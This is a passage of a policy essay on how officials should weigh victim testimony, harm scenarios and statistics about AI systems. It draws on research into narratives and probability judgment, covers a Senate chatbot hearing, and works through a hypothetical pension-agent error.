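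The second experiment tested memory. At the start of the survey, officials read either about Juan, who had a bad experience with the tax service, or about the percentage of users who complained about the service. After some unrelated questions they wrote down what they remembered, and coders who didn't know which text each official had read scored the answers from 0 to 2. Officials who read the story averaged 0.79, and those who read the statistic averaged 0.59. Both averages are low, and an official could get full marks for remembering that the tax service had reported "a percentage" of bad experiences without remembering the percentage. The test therefore measured whether officials remembered the subject, which isn't enough to judge how large the problem is.

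In the third experiment, officials chose which of two news articles to read, one on wildfires and one on droughts. For half of them, the wildfire headline quoted a victim and the drought headline described the general problem; for the other half, it was the reverse. Most chose the drought article either way (86% in one group and 79% in the other, p = 0.21). Cruz found no sign that a personal headline attracted more readers, but so many officials preferred the drought article that a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

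Only 11% to 13% of the officials Cruz contacted took part. Of those who did, 93% were local politicians, and women and left-wing politicians were overrepresented. They answered right after reading a few lines, without time to think or consult staff or colleagues. National legislators with that time and support might do better, but nobody has shown that they do.

### What a click measures

In a 2021 field experiment, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy and tracked how many engaged with the material they offered. Emails built around a narrative drew as much engagement as emails built around expert information.

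This fits Cruz's main result. Stories did not attract more attention than general information in either study, but when officials in Cruz's study saw both, the story dominated their rating. Two studies with such different designs can't establish a rule, but they give little support to the common advice that politicians will only look at a technical subject if it comes with a victim's story.

Engagement also doesn't measure accuracy. A staff member who opens a link about facial recognition may come away believing that the system misidentifies one person in ten or one in a million, and the click is counted the same way. Suppose a narrative and an expert summary about the benefits tool are each read by 200 offices. If readers of the summary estimate 7,000 wrongful refusals a year and readers of the narrative estimate 80,000, the two emails score equally on engagement, but only the summary left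 readers close to the true figure of 8,000. A researcher could detect this difference by adding one question about the number. The experiment also took place before ChatGPT, when most legislators had heard far less about AI, so the same emails might do better or worse today.

### Why advocates bring the worst case

A model by the economists Arjada Bardhi and Nina Bobkova helps clarify how much a policymaker can learn from one person's account. In the model, a policymaker consults a small group of citizens about a policy. Each citizen can find out how the policy affects someone in their own position. This is informative about people in similar positions and less so about everyone else, so what the policymaker learns depends on who is in the group.

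In their model, the policymaker picks the citizens. At a hearing, an advocate who wants a particular decision has often picked the witnesses. The advocate can search through many cases and present one. That account can be true in every detail, but the committee doesn't see the cases the advocate passed over. A rate is harder to select this way because it has to include the mild cases along with the terrible ones.

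Some arithmetic shows how much the search matters. Suppose a committee wants to know whether 1% or 0.1% of wrongly refused claimants lose their homes. If it picks one refused claimant at random and that person has lost their home, this is ten times as likely under the higher rate, so it is strong evidence for it. Now suppose an advocacy group is in touch with n refused claimants and will bring someone who lost their home if it can find one. At a rate of p, the chance that it can is

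1 − (1 − p)^n

With 500 claimants, the chance of finding such a witness is 99% at the higher rate and 39% at the lower one, so the witness is only about 2.5 times as likely to appear at the higher rate. With 5,000 claimants, the chance is over 99% at either rate, so the committee would almost certainly hear the same devastating account whether 80 or eight of the tool's 8,000 victims had lost their homes.

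Companies can also search for witnesses who support their case, and the vendor of the screening tool can easily find a claimant who got a payment in an hour after years of waiting in queues. Searching for witnesses doesn't imply bad faith. An advocacy group usually can't see the agency's files, so it may have only individual cases to present, and it naturally brings the people who most need help.

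An official should ask every organization that proposes a witness how many people it considered. Knowing the size of the search can help the official draw better conclusions, even from a failure to find a witness. If a well-connected group asks 5,000 refused claimants and finds none who lost a home, that outcome is probably very rare, or the people it happened to are out of reach.

The search for witnesses affected who testified in the Senate. All three parents had found lawyers and recovered their sons' chats, and all three cases were extreme. The senators heard from no family with a milder case, and from nobody who had found a chatbot helpful. Cruz notes that the problem is wider, because people who contact politicians tend to be wealthier and better connected than average. In the benefits tool example, claimants would seldom be among them.

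### What a witness can establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that a harm can happen, which is useful when people in authority don't believe it can. Doe testified that when the family took her son to a psychologist, they were told that a chatbot "isn't real". When she asked whether it would matter more if a person had said those things to him, the answer was always yes.

A witness can also explain how the harm unfolded. According to Raine, Adam first used ChatGPT for homework, came to treat it as his closest companion, and avoided his father for the last month or so of his life. An analyst who knows this sequence knows to look for long conversations that change subject over months, which a test with a single alarming question would miss. Witnesses can also convey severity, which files record badly. A company's log might show that an account became inactive, while Doe could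 describe a boy under constant monitoring and siblings who had seen him hurt himself.

Testimony is perhaps most useful on safeguards, because a family can list everything that was supposed to help. Doe had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and the app store rated Character.AI as suitable from age 12, but none of this stopped the chats. ChatGPT gave Adam referrals to a hotline but continued the conversation when he ignored them. An engineer can reproduce and fix each of these specific failures, even if it turns out to have affected few people.

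Witnesses cannot establish how common a harm is. A hundred parents with similar stories would establish that there were at least a hundred cases, which matters if a company has called the harm hypothetical. Calculating a rate would also require the number of people exposed and the number of unreported cases, and no parent can supply either.

Some harms are easier to trace to a cause than others. When a screening tool stops a woman's payments because it misread a change of address, her file can show the error, the refusal and the missing money, which leaves little doubt about the cause. Suicide has many causes, so it is harder to know whether a death would have happened anyway. Raine told the senators he believed his son would be alive if ChatGPT had answered one of Adam's messages differently. He may be right, but no log can confirm it, because the log contains only the conversation that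 took place. Investigators can check the parts of his claim that left evidence, such as whether Adam had been in distress before he began using ChatGPT and how it replied as he got worse. Studies that compare many similar users can then estimate whether such replies raise the risk of suicide in general.

### The right to be heard

Some people would object to judging testimony by whether it makes officials more accurate. They would say that anyone harmed by a system is entitled to speak to the officials with power over it, whether or not the officials learn anything. Courts let victims speak at sentencing partly for this reason.

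Doe testified that Character.AI's maker had forced her family into private arbitration and was fighting to keep the lawsuit out of public view. The Senate hearing was the first time she had told her story in public. If the committee had turned her away because it already had enough accounts of self-harm, she would have had almost nowhere to tell it.

But the right to be heard belongs to everyone harmed, including people whose accounts are less dramatic. If the tool wrongly refuses 8,000 people and three of them testify, the other 7,997 have not been heard. A committee that takes the right seriously should give all of them a way to be heard, such as written or recorded statements that staff must read and summarize. It also owes a hearing to people accused of causing the harm. The chatbot companies declined theirs, so they have little basis for complaining of unfairness, but the senators still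 missed the information they could have provided.

Being heard is different from setting priorities. A bereaved father can reasonably demand that legislators listen to him and answer him. He can't reasonably demand that they investigate chatbots before benefits tools regardless of the numbers, because the claimants who were refused benefits have the same standing as he does. These two principles would conflict if officials couldn't hear him without distorting that choice, but usually they can. An official can rank the harms provisionally before the hearing, listen, and then record any change to the ranking and the reason for it. Learning that a chatbot's hotline referral doesn't end the chat would be a good reason. If the official changed the ranking because they can't stop thinking about the boy, it is honest to write that down, and colleagues should be able to see it and discuss it.

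I would therefore not exclude testimony to protect accuracy.

### Choosing and checking the witnesses

A committee can get most of the value of testimony, with less of the distortion, by deciding how it will choose each witness before it knows who the witnesses will be. It should publish the rule so that anyone can check whether the committee followed it. For the benefits tool, where reviewers redid 500 refusals by hand and found 40 wrong, the plan might look like this.

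| Seat | How the committee fills it | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Two typical claimants | A random draw from the 40 wrongful refusals | How did the error come to light, and how long did it take to correct? |
| One severe case | The person among the 40 who lost most, or someone an advocacy group proposes | How bad can it get, and what would have prevented it? |
| One claimant whom the tool served well | A random draw from correct approvals | What would people lose if the agency withdrew it? |
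| One caseworker | A random draw from staff who handle appeals, without a manager present | Which errors keep coming back, and whom did you tell? |
| One engineer | The person who ran the tests before release, whom the committee names itself | Which failures did you know about, and what did you change? |

The chair should tell the audience which two claimants were drawn at random. They are included because an official who meets only the person who lost a home will picture every wrongful refusal ending that way. Two cases can't show the error rate, but the check of 500 files has already supplied it. Some people will decline to appear, and those with the most to hide or the least time off work may decline most often. The committee should therefore record each time someone declines and draw a replacement. It should also offer anonymity and the option of testifying in writing, since telling such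 a story in public can be painful.

Choosing witnesses to chatbot harms is harder because there is no list of cases. A committee could ask clinics, school counselors, crisis lines and lawyers for cases and draw witnesses from each source separately. This would still miss teenagers who never told anyone, but a family without a lawyer would have a chance of being chosen.

Staff should check each account against the records before the hearing. Cross-examining a bereaved mother in public is unkind, and in September 2025 no senator tried, so the accounts went untested. Staff need the whole chat log, because either side can choose excerpts that help its case. They can note who first raised self-harm, what the system replied each time, when a safeguard activated and what the user did next. A legislature may be able to get records that a family can't. Garcia said she had not been allowed to see some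 of her son's last messages, and a committee with subpoena power could demand them and keep them confidential.

Engineers and frontline staff can answer questions that victims can't. Raine alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into one week to beat its competitors. He couldn't have known this first-hand, but the people who did the testing would. Robodebt's compliance officer had warned her managers in 2016 and 2017, long before a royal commission called witnesses. If a company refuses to send anyone, the committee can publish its questions and list which ones remain unanswered. Companies that stay away from hearings still influence the law in other ways. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have been trying to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their main products. A public list of unanswered questions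 would make it harder for them to do this quietly.

Finally, the official's papers should give, beside each account, the rate at which such harm occurs. For a severe case, the entry might read: "Ms. A lost her home after ten weeks without payment. The tool wrongly refuses between 5,600 and 10,400 people a year, out of two million claimants. We don't know how many of them lose their homes." For a chatbot case, the papers may have to state that nobody knows the rate, and list what the company would have to disclose to work it out.

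The officials in Cruz's study were given a rate with the story, but it didn't help them much. The rate was a percentage at the end of a paragraph, with nothing to compare it to. Putting the rate first and explaining what a normal rate would be might work better, though Cruz didn't test that. A stricter safeguard is to ask the official for a new estimate after the testimony and compare it with the dated estimate made beforehand. If the estimate has risen from 8,000 to 20,000 and the witness described only her own case, the official should go back to the first figure.

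## Writing concrete scenarios of harm

A committee can't hear testimony about a harm that hasn't happened yet. Even after a harm has happened, it may find no useful witness, because the people affected don't know the cause. A pensioner whose payments stop may blame a clerk, when software merged her file with someone else's. In either case, the committee has to rely on a scenario.

Scenarios need more care than testimony because there are no chat logs or case files to check them against. The details that make a scenario easy to follow also tend to make it seem more likely than it is.

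### Explaining a harm and predicting it

Some scenarios are meant to show how a harm could happen. For example, a memo about the benefits tool misreading a change of address might be meant only to show that nothing in the current system would prevent the error. An engineer can test that claim by entering a change of address. If the system lacks a safeguard, adding one is probably worthwhile even if the chance of harm this year is one in 1,000.

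The same memo becomes a forecast if the writer claims that the error is likely to happen this year. A forecast needs a probability, and so does any scenario that an official will use to rank harms. Readers can easily mistake an explanation for a forecast, because after agreeing that every step is possible, they may conclude that the whole sequence is probable. The writer should say at the top whether the memo is an explanation or a forecast.

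### Multiplying the steps

By the conjunction rule, two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. For a scenario with several steps, the probability that all of them happen is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. If a scenario has five steps and each has a 70% chance, the whole sequence has a probability of

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

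Most readers would call each step likely, but the full sequence has only about a 17% chance of happening. Adding to the memo that the error happens in December lowers the probability further, because it could also happen in June.

This arithmetic can also mislead in the other direction, by making a harm look less likely than it is. The 17% applies to one route, and the same harm may have others. With five independent routes at 17% each, the chance that at least one leads to the harm is about 60%. The steps may also share a cause. An agency too short of staff to catch the first error will probably miss the later ones too, so the chances might be 70% for the first step and 90% for each of the other four, which gives 46% for the whole route. Someone who wants a harm to look negligible can split it into a dozen steps and give each a modest probability without considering how they are connected.

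### Why detail makes a harm seem likelier

In July 1982, psychologists questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. But a suspension that follows an invasion is still a suspension, so the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

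The invasion seems to have raised the estimate because it gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension. In another experiment from the same research, 58% of 115 students thought it more probable that a man chosen at random from a health survey had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, so the age could not help explain the heart attack, only 29% of a new group made the equivalent mistake. A scenario writer supplies causal links deliberately, because readers couldn't follow the mechanism without them.

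Simply picturing an event can have a similar effect. In a 1978 study by John Carroll, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 election rated his chances higher than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. In 1985, Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who imagined symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. Both studies predate preregistration, so the direction of their effects deserves more trust than the size.

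### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. When someone weighs a hypothesis H against an alternative A, the judged probability of H is

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s is "support", the strength of the evidence that the person has in mind for each. Splitting a hypothesis into specific possibilities, which the theory calls unpacking, tends to increase its support.

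Suppose an official is estimating whether an AI system will wrongly stop somebody's pension this year, and has 2 units of support for "yes" and 8 for "no". The judged probability is 2/10, or 20%. A memo then describes three ways it could happen, which doubles the support for "yes" to 4 and raises the probability to 4/12, or 33%. If the memo also described the safeguards in enough detail to double the support for "no" to 16, the probability would return to 4/20, or 20%.

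The rise to 33% may be justified. The official may never have thought of one of the three routes, in which case the original 20% was too low. But the judgment can also rise when the official learns nothing new, just because the memo has drawn attention to one side.

Experts are susceptible too. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) reports a study in which 52 physicians at Tel Aviv University read about a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes had to happen, so the estimates should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%.

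When the researchers gave medical students the same case and asked only about surviving or dying in hospital, the average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. The inflation therefore came from asking about one specific outcome without mentioning several others. An official who reads a single detailed scenario is in the same position as the physicians. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend spelling out the alternatives and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail.

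Detail doesn't always make something seem more likely, however. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 students questions such as how likely it was that Sarah, an eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, hated some types of pets. Across the questions, the average answer was 56% when the researchers gave no example and 57% when they gave a typical one, such as tarantulas. With an unlikely example, such as horses, it fell to 45%, even though the question still covered every other type of pet.

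This result contradicts part of support theory, under which unpacking shouldn't lower a probability. It also matters when choosing an example of an AI harm. If a memo illustrates the dangers of a pension system with an elaborate plot by the software to bankrupt the state, an official may give too little weight to ordinary errors in the same system.

### When experts imagine too many futures

Consultants sell scenario exercises to companies on the promise that imagining a wider range of futures makes people less overconfident. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert predictions, tested this on political experts. He had them work through detailed ways in which Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterward, the average total for Canada was 158% (Econlib, 2006).

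The experts also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, which made their forecasts less accurate. The effect was strongest among open-minded specialists in the subject, whom Tetlock had otherwise found to be better forecasters than those committed to one big theory. The committed theorists dismissed the odd scenarios, so their estimates lost less accuracy.

The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the total of the estimates. Quebec came within about a percentage point of voting for independence in 1995, and if it had left, the experts who imagined a breakup might have looked accurate. But probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happened to Canada. Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would fix the total, but if the exercise had inflated some estimates more than others, their relative sizes would still be wrong.

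For an oversight body, the danger is greatest when staff write several alarming scenarios about the same system. An official might give a 30% chance to each of four outcomes that can't happen together, without noticing that these add up to 120% even before counting the chance that the system works normally. Scenario training for a later forecasting tournament included a warning about such totals.

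The same problem could arise in a tabletop exercise, where a facilitator reveals an imaginary incident stage by stage and officials decide what to do. The exercise may show that nobody in the room knows who has the authority to shut an AI system down, which is useful to learn whatever the probability of the incident. But the participants also spend hours picturing one route to disaster, and a feedback form about whether the day was useful won't detect any effect on their probability estimates. The organizers should ask for the probabilities of a complete set of outcomes, including an uneventful year, before and after the exercise. Comparing any change in the answers with that among officials who haven't yet taken part would show whether the exercise caused it.

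### Readers who know that a story is irrelevant

Labeling a scenario "invented" may not fully prevent it from influencing people. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked 1,500 people to estimate what percentage of analysts had rated each of four imaginary companies positively. With no other information, the best guess was 50%. Participants saw one analyst's verdict, good or bad, on each company. For two of the companies, the verdict came with a short story, such as a glowing account of the firm's leaders.

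Participants then learned whether the verdict was about that company or an unrelated one. If it was about another company, they should have gone back to 50%, and they could earn a bonus for accuracy. Their estimates stayed an average of 1.3 percentage points from 50%, in the direction of the verdict, after an irrelevant verdict alone, and 4.2 points after one with a story. In a version where people knew the information was irrelevant before they saw it, a verdict with a story still moved their estimates by 3.5 points, compared with 0.5 for a verdict alone.

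In a follow-up with 1,000 people, participants were more confident in their estimates after an irrelevant story (41.6 on a scale from 0 to 100) than after an irrelevant verdict alone (37.6), although the story made their estimates less accurate. People with larger errors also tended to be more confident, and this tendency was stronger after stories.

The verdict that Musolff and colleagues call quantitative information was a single positive or negative opinion, not a count or a rate. The experiments therefore don't show what happens when an official learns that a figure such as 8,000 wrongful refusals is false. The effects are also small, and the online participants judged imaginary companies, so they had none of the background knowledge an official has about a pension agency. Still, the experiments suggest that a disclaimer at the top of a scenario isn't enough by itself.

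Neutral wording might help. When the researchers replaced the glowing or damning stories with dull descriptions of the company's offices and products, they found no significant difference between the story and the verdict alone. This result is too uncertain to support their conclusion that neutral wording eliminated the effect, because the confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.7 to 2.4 points, and the original written stories had produced a difference of 2.4. Still, a scenario writer loses nothing by describing what the system did without words like "heartless" and "devastating".

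The researchers also suggest that policymakers pair figures with evocative content so that the message survives later counter-stories. This is sensible advice when the message is true, but an official who later learns that a scenario was mistaken ought to be able to discard it.

### Do catastrophic scenarios crowd out present harms?

Some critics worry that stories about AI destroying humanity distract people from harms AI is already causing. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes how Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

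Headlines about catastrophe made participants more afraid of it, but no less concerned about present harms such as biased decisions and job losses. Participants worried more about these harms than about catastrophe, whatever they had read.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, that people have a fixed amount of worry to share out. But officials have a fixed amount of staff time. An official with enough staff for only one investigation could become more worried about a catastrophe, stay just as worried about the benefits tool, and still assign the investigators to the catastrophe. To find out whether scenarios have this effect, researchers would have to ask participants to divide a budget.

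In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) agree that the public cares more about immediate harms, and argue that campaigners should use this to build public demand for AI regulation, including measures against the most extreme risks. They think talk of extinction makes people defensive and feels too remote from their lives, so campaigners should talk about jobs, children and relationships instead.

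To test this, they showed 18 messages, four at a time, to 1,063 Americans, who picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk did worst. But the messages differed in subject as well as concreteness. People may care more about jobs than about extinction, or think job losses are more likely. A better test of concreteness would compare an abstract and a concrete message about the same harm. The results also give little evidence that telling a story makes a message more compelling, since one of the weakest messages was a one-line story about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality.

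This research is about mobilization and doesn't measure whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that vivid cases such as Adam Raine's suicide lead people to think such deaths are more common than they may be. They recommend such stories anyway, "regardless of how common they may be", because the stories make the public pay attention to AI. A campaigner may decide this is a fair way to compete with the technology industry's lobbyists. But someone preparing evidence for an official can't do the same, because the official may need to know how common the harm is.

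Hypothetical harms can move people. In Ward's experiment with stories about AI, readers found the only hypothetical story the most compelling. An official's reaction to a scenario is therefore a poor guide to its probability, whether the scenario is about a lost job or a chemical attack.

### A worked scenario

Suppose a state pension agency plans to use an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as changing records as well as answering questions. The agent will look for duplicate records, merge them and stop any duplicate payments. A staff member writes this scenario to explain how it could cut off someone's pension:

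> In March, the agent finds two records with the same name and date of birth and merges them. They belong to two different women. The agent treats one of the pensions as a duplicate and stops it. A caseworker is supposed to approve every stop, but a supervisor has turned on automatic approval to clear a backlog. The nightly check looks for large changes in total spending, so it misses a single stopped pension. The agency's letter goes to the other woman's address. When the woman without a pension calls the helpline, the operator sees one record with payments going out as normal. She goes nine weeks without money before she proves she is a different person.

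The next task is to list only the steps the harm requires and estimate the chance of each, given that the earlier ones have happened. The list should leave out the month, which doesn't matter, and the backlog, because the agent could bypass the caseworker for other reasons. People who run the agency's systems should each make the estimates alone, before reading the story or comparing answers.

The invented figures below are for the agent's first year and for at least one pensioner.

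| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance that the sequence ends before this step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent merges the records of two different people | 90% | 10% |
| It stops a pension without a caseworker's approval | 50% | 45% |
| The nightly check misses the stopped payment | 60% | 18% |
| The agency's letter goes to the wrong address | 70% | 8% |
| The pensioner goes at least eight weeks without money | 40% | 11% |
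| All five steps happen | | 8% |

The last column adds up to 100%, so an official can see how much probability is left for the harm, and that the caseworker's approval is the most important safeguard because it has a 45% chance of ending the sequence.

The memo should state that the estimates are uncertain. If the staff's lowest plausible figures were 80%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 20%, the result would be about 1%. If their highest were 95%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 60%, it would be about 29%. All five estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, but 8% is still a rough estimate. It also covers only one route. The agent might instead stop a pension after misreading a death notice, for example, so the memo should list the other known routes and give each a rough probability. The agency would have to estimate separately how many pensioners would lose money, based on the number of records at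 risk.

The official should also read a version in which the harm is stopped, written in as much detail:

> In March, the agent merges two records that have the same name and date of birth but belong to different women. It treats one pension as a duplicate and tries to stop it, but the payment system holds the request until a caseworker approves it. The caseworker notices that the original records had different addresses and bank accounts. She calls both women, confirms that they are different people and separates the records. Both pensions arrive on time. The caseworker reports the error, and the agency searches for other merged records with two bank accounts. It finds three more and corrects them before the next payment date.

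This is the most likely of the six endings in the table. After reading it, the official has seen both sides described in detail and has something specific to ask about, such as whether anyone can turn the approval rule off.

Finally, the memo should state what observation would show that the scenario is wrong. The agency could set up a copy of its payment system and have the agent try to stop pensions without approval. If the system blocked every attempt and no supervisor could override it, the sequence would fail at that step. If testers found that automatic approval was already on, the chance of that step would rise from 50% to nearly 100%, and the chance of the whole sequence would double to about 15%.

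Testing the merging step takes more care. Staff could give the agent 300 pairs of records, each pair belonging to two different people with the same name and date of birth. If it merged none of them, the true error rate would probably be below 1%, because a higher rate would produce at least one error more than 95% of the time. But an agency with 2,000 such pairs in its files could still have as many as 20 bad merges, so this result wouldn't rule the scenario out. The memo should state how many pairs the agency would have to test to rule it out, and the date by which it will have tested them.

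## Presenting statistics so that size counts

An accurate estimate doesn't help much if an official gives a harm to 80,000 people about the same weight as a harm to 8,000. Experienced US federal employees come close to this when they value public programs, even when they can see the numbers. Two ways of presenting the numbers have reduced the problem, but both need changes before anyone uses them for AI harms.

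### How officials value impact

Toma and Bell surveyed federal employees who work with evidence about programs. The survey was run by the federal Office of Evaluation Sciences. Toma and Bell report 191 participants from 22 agencies, while the office's summary, *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, gives 192. Each participant read about six imaginary programs and chose the highest cost at which they would fund each one, from less than $1,000 to $1 billion.

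The descriptions listed how many people a program reached, how long its effects lasted and what kind of outcome it changed. Some programs changed an outcome that mattered in itself, such as joining a health group. Others changed only an earlier step, such as clicking on an advertisement for the group. Toma and Bell varied these features at random and multiplied them to measure impact. Suppose a program reaches a million people, gets an extra 10% of them to click, and one in 100 of those people joins for a year:

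1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 1 year = 1,000 person-years

The officials' elasticity was 0.33, so they valued a program with ten times the impact only about 2.1 times as much. A constant elasticity of 0.33 implies that doubling the impact raises the valuation by about 26% (2^0.33 ≈ 1.26), not the 33% that the Office of Evaluation Sciences reports. Among 500 members of the US public the elasticity was 0.21, though the difference could be due to chance.

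The officials responded most to how long the effects lasted (an elasticity of 0.58) and much less to how many people the program reached (0.24). At an elasticity of 0.24, they value a program that reaches ten times as many people only 1.7 times as much. That is a bad sign for judging AI systems, which differ enormously in how many people they affect.

Officials' preferences may explain part of this low sensitivity. But when Toma and Bell asked 250 other members of the public how much a valuation should rise if impact rises tenfold, the typical answer was tenfold. Respondents expected other people's valuations to rise ninefold. People who think valuations should rise tenfold would probably see an elasticity of 0.21 as a mistake.

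### Two decision aids

The side-by-side aid showed the best version of a program on the same page as a version that was worse on one feature. The impact calculator did arithmetic on information already provided, showing the yearly cost per person helped beside each possible price. At a price of $3 million, a program with 1,000 person-years of impact costs $3,000 per person per year, and one with 10,000 costs $300.

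| Who made the valuation | Elasticity | Increase in valuation for ten times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| Officials, no aid | 0.33 | 2.1 times |
| Officials, impact calculator | 0.53 | 3.4 times |
| Officials, side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times |
| Public, no aid | 0.21 | 1.6 times |
| Public, both aids together | 0.60 | 4.0 times |

Toma and Bell pooled the officials' results for the two aids and found an average gain of 0.20, enough to raise the increase from 2.1 times to about 3.4 times. Both aids worked mainly by lowering officials' valuations of weak programs. The side-by-side page helped officials see which version was better, but they still distinguished poorly among the three weaker versions, whose impact differed by up to a factor of 100. Showing two versions that differ in one number also suggests to officials that the number matters, which may account for some of the gain.

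The officials were no more sensitive to impact on later pages that had no aid. Using the aids once doesn't seem to teach people to do without them, so staff would need to include them in every briefing.

Neither aid transfers directly to AI harms, because Toma and Bell told participants to assume that each program would work exactly as described, and we can't be that certain about most AI harms. We may not even know whether a chatbot harms more people than it helps. If staff put a guess into an impact calculator, the official will see a precise result and may forget that it rests on a guess. Because the aids lower valuations at the bottom of the scale, they could also lead an official to dismiss a harm that looks small only because nobody has counted it.

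Toma and Bell's pairs were also versions of the same program. Someone has to choose a common scale before a calculator can compare lost income with suicide.

### Large numbers from weak studies

Making size stand out has a drawback, because officials already pay so much attention to large effects that they overlook how weak the evidence is. The People Lab emailed local government employees and had the 1,713 who responded, 0.7% of the total, choose between imaginary programs described in 15-row tables. They were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a program with a large effect than one with no effect. Increasing the sample in the study behind a program from 20 people to 5,000 added only 3.2 points. Using a randomized experiment instead of a focus group added 2.2, which could be due to chance. A large effect also made the study behind the program seem more reliable to them.

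The wording of the effect mattered more than the method. A program with a large effect was over 10 points more likely to be recommended when the table gave the effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points or standard deviations. In the housing version, the eviction rate started at 6% and had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across cities, so falls of half a standard deviation, 1.5 percentage points and 25% would all be the same change.

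*Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports similar results from three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six European countries. The politicians gave less credit to imprecise estimates, correlations and samples of whoever was easiest to reach. But most still treated unreliable evidence as informative, and when the effect was large, weak evidence persuaded them as much as strong evidence. More professionalized politicians were no better at judging the evidence.

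Other studies are more encouraging. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment with 232 elected local officials in which strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. The strong messages summarized several large studies and the weak ones described a small study or an anecdote, so they differed in content as well as quality. *How Research Affects Policy* (2020) found that Brazilian mayors valued studies with larger samples more. Officials may notice evidence quality when it is prominent but miss it when it is one row among 15.

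Training can also help. Pereira and Zelizer (2026), in *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, randomly assigned 150 local politicians to a two-hour course on either using evidence or citizens' assemblies. The evidence course improved their statistical literacy and made them willing to pay more for evidence. But the experiments with 3,500 politicians suggest that people who understand statistics can still be persuaded by a large, unreliable number.

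### When the numbers contradict an official's views

In 2014, researchers tested whether Danish city councillors could read simple statistics about politically divisive services. One experiment gave councillors imaginary counts of satisfied and dissatisfied parents at two schools and asked which school performed better. To answer correctly, they had to work out that 84% of parents were satisfied with one school and 75% with the other.

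About three-quarters of the councillors answered correctly when the researchers called the schools A and B, and their political views made no significant difference. Those views mattered a great deal when the researchers called the schools public and private. Across this experiment and a similar one about road maintenance, 84–98% of councillors answered correctly when the figures fitted their views on privatization, but only 38–61% did when the figures strongly contradicted them.

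A third experiment tested whether more evidence would help all 954 councillors. They saw success rates for public and private rehabilitation centers, covering one, three or five types of injury. Every added set of figures favored the same provider by about the same margin. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one set of figures to 50 with five, mostly because supporters' accuracy rose from 77% to 92%. Opponents' accuracy changed little. The pattern was similar when the public provider was better, but it wasn't statistically significant.

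Asking politicians for reasons may not fix this. In a version of the experiment by Christensen and Moynihan, participants had to write an argument for their answer. This made members of the public rely less on their prior attitudes, but politicians relied on theirs more.

An official who championed the benefits tool might misread a table that compares it with caseworkers. Staff could label the two "method A" and "method B", ask which one wrongly refuses more people, and reveal the names after the official answers. They could also give the rates, so nobody has to calculate them. Neither change is certain to work, but the Danish results with schools A and B are a good reason to try hiding the names. The official should write any justification only after answering the factual question.

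### Good news and wide ranges

An official who already has an estimate must decide how far to change it when a new figure arrives. The standard rule is

new estimate = old estimate + k × (new figure − old estimate)

where k is the variance of the old estimate divided by the sum of the two variances. A precise new figure should therefore change the estimate more than an imprecise one.

Suppose an official estimates that the benefits tool wrongly refuses 3,000 people a year, with a standard deviation of 1,000. A random check of 500 refusals then gives a figure of 8,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,200. This makes k about 0.41, so the official's estimate should move about 41% of the way from 3,000 to 8,000, to about 5,050. If staff had checked only 125 refusals and found the same figure, the standard deviation would be about 2,400, k would be about 0.15 and the new estimate would be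 about 3,740.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested how closely people follow this rule. They asked policymakers, development staff and researchers to estimate how much a program would raise school enrollment. Participants then saw two imaginary results, above or below their first estimate, and estimated again. Most took part at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices.

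They changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news, and they seemed to pay too little attention to the width of confidence intervals, though the second result was statistically significant in only one of the three main analyses. In a simulation based on both biases, someone who had read six studies would expect a program to raise enrollment by 4.5 percentage points, when the rule gives 4.1. That person would also be too confident, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

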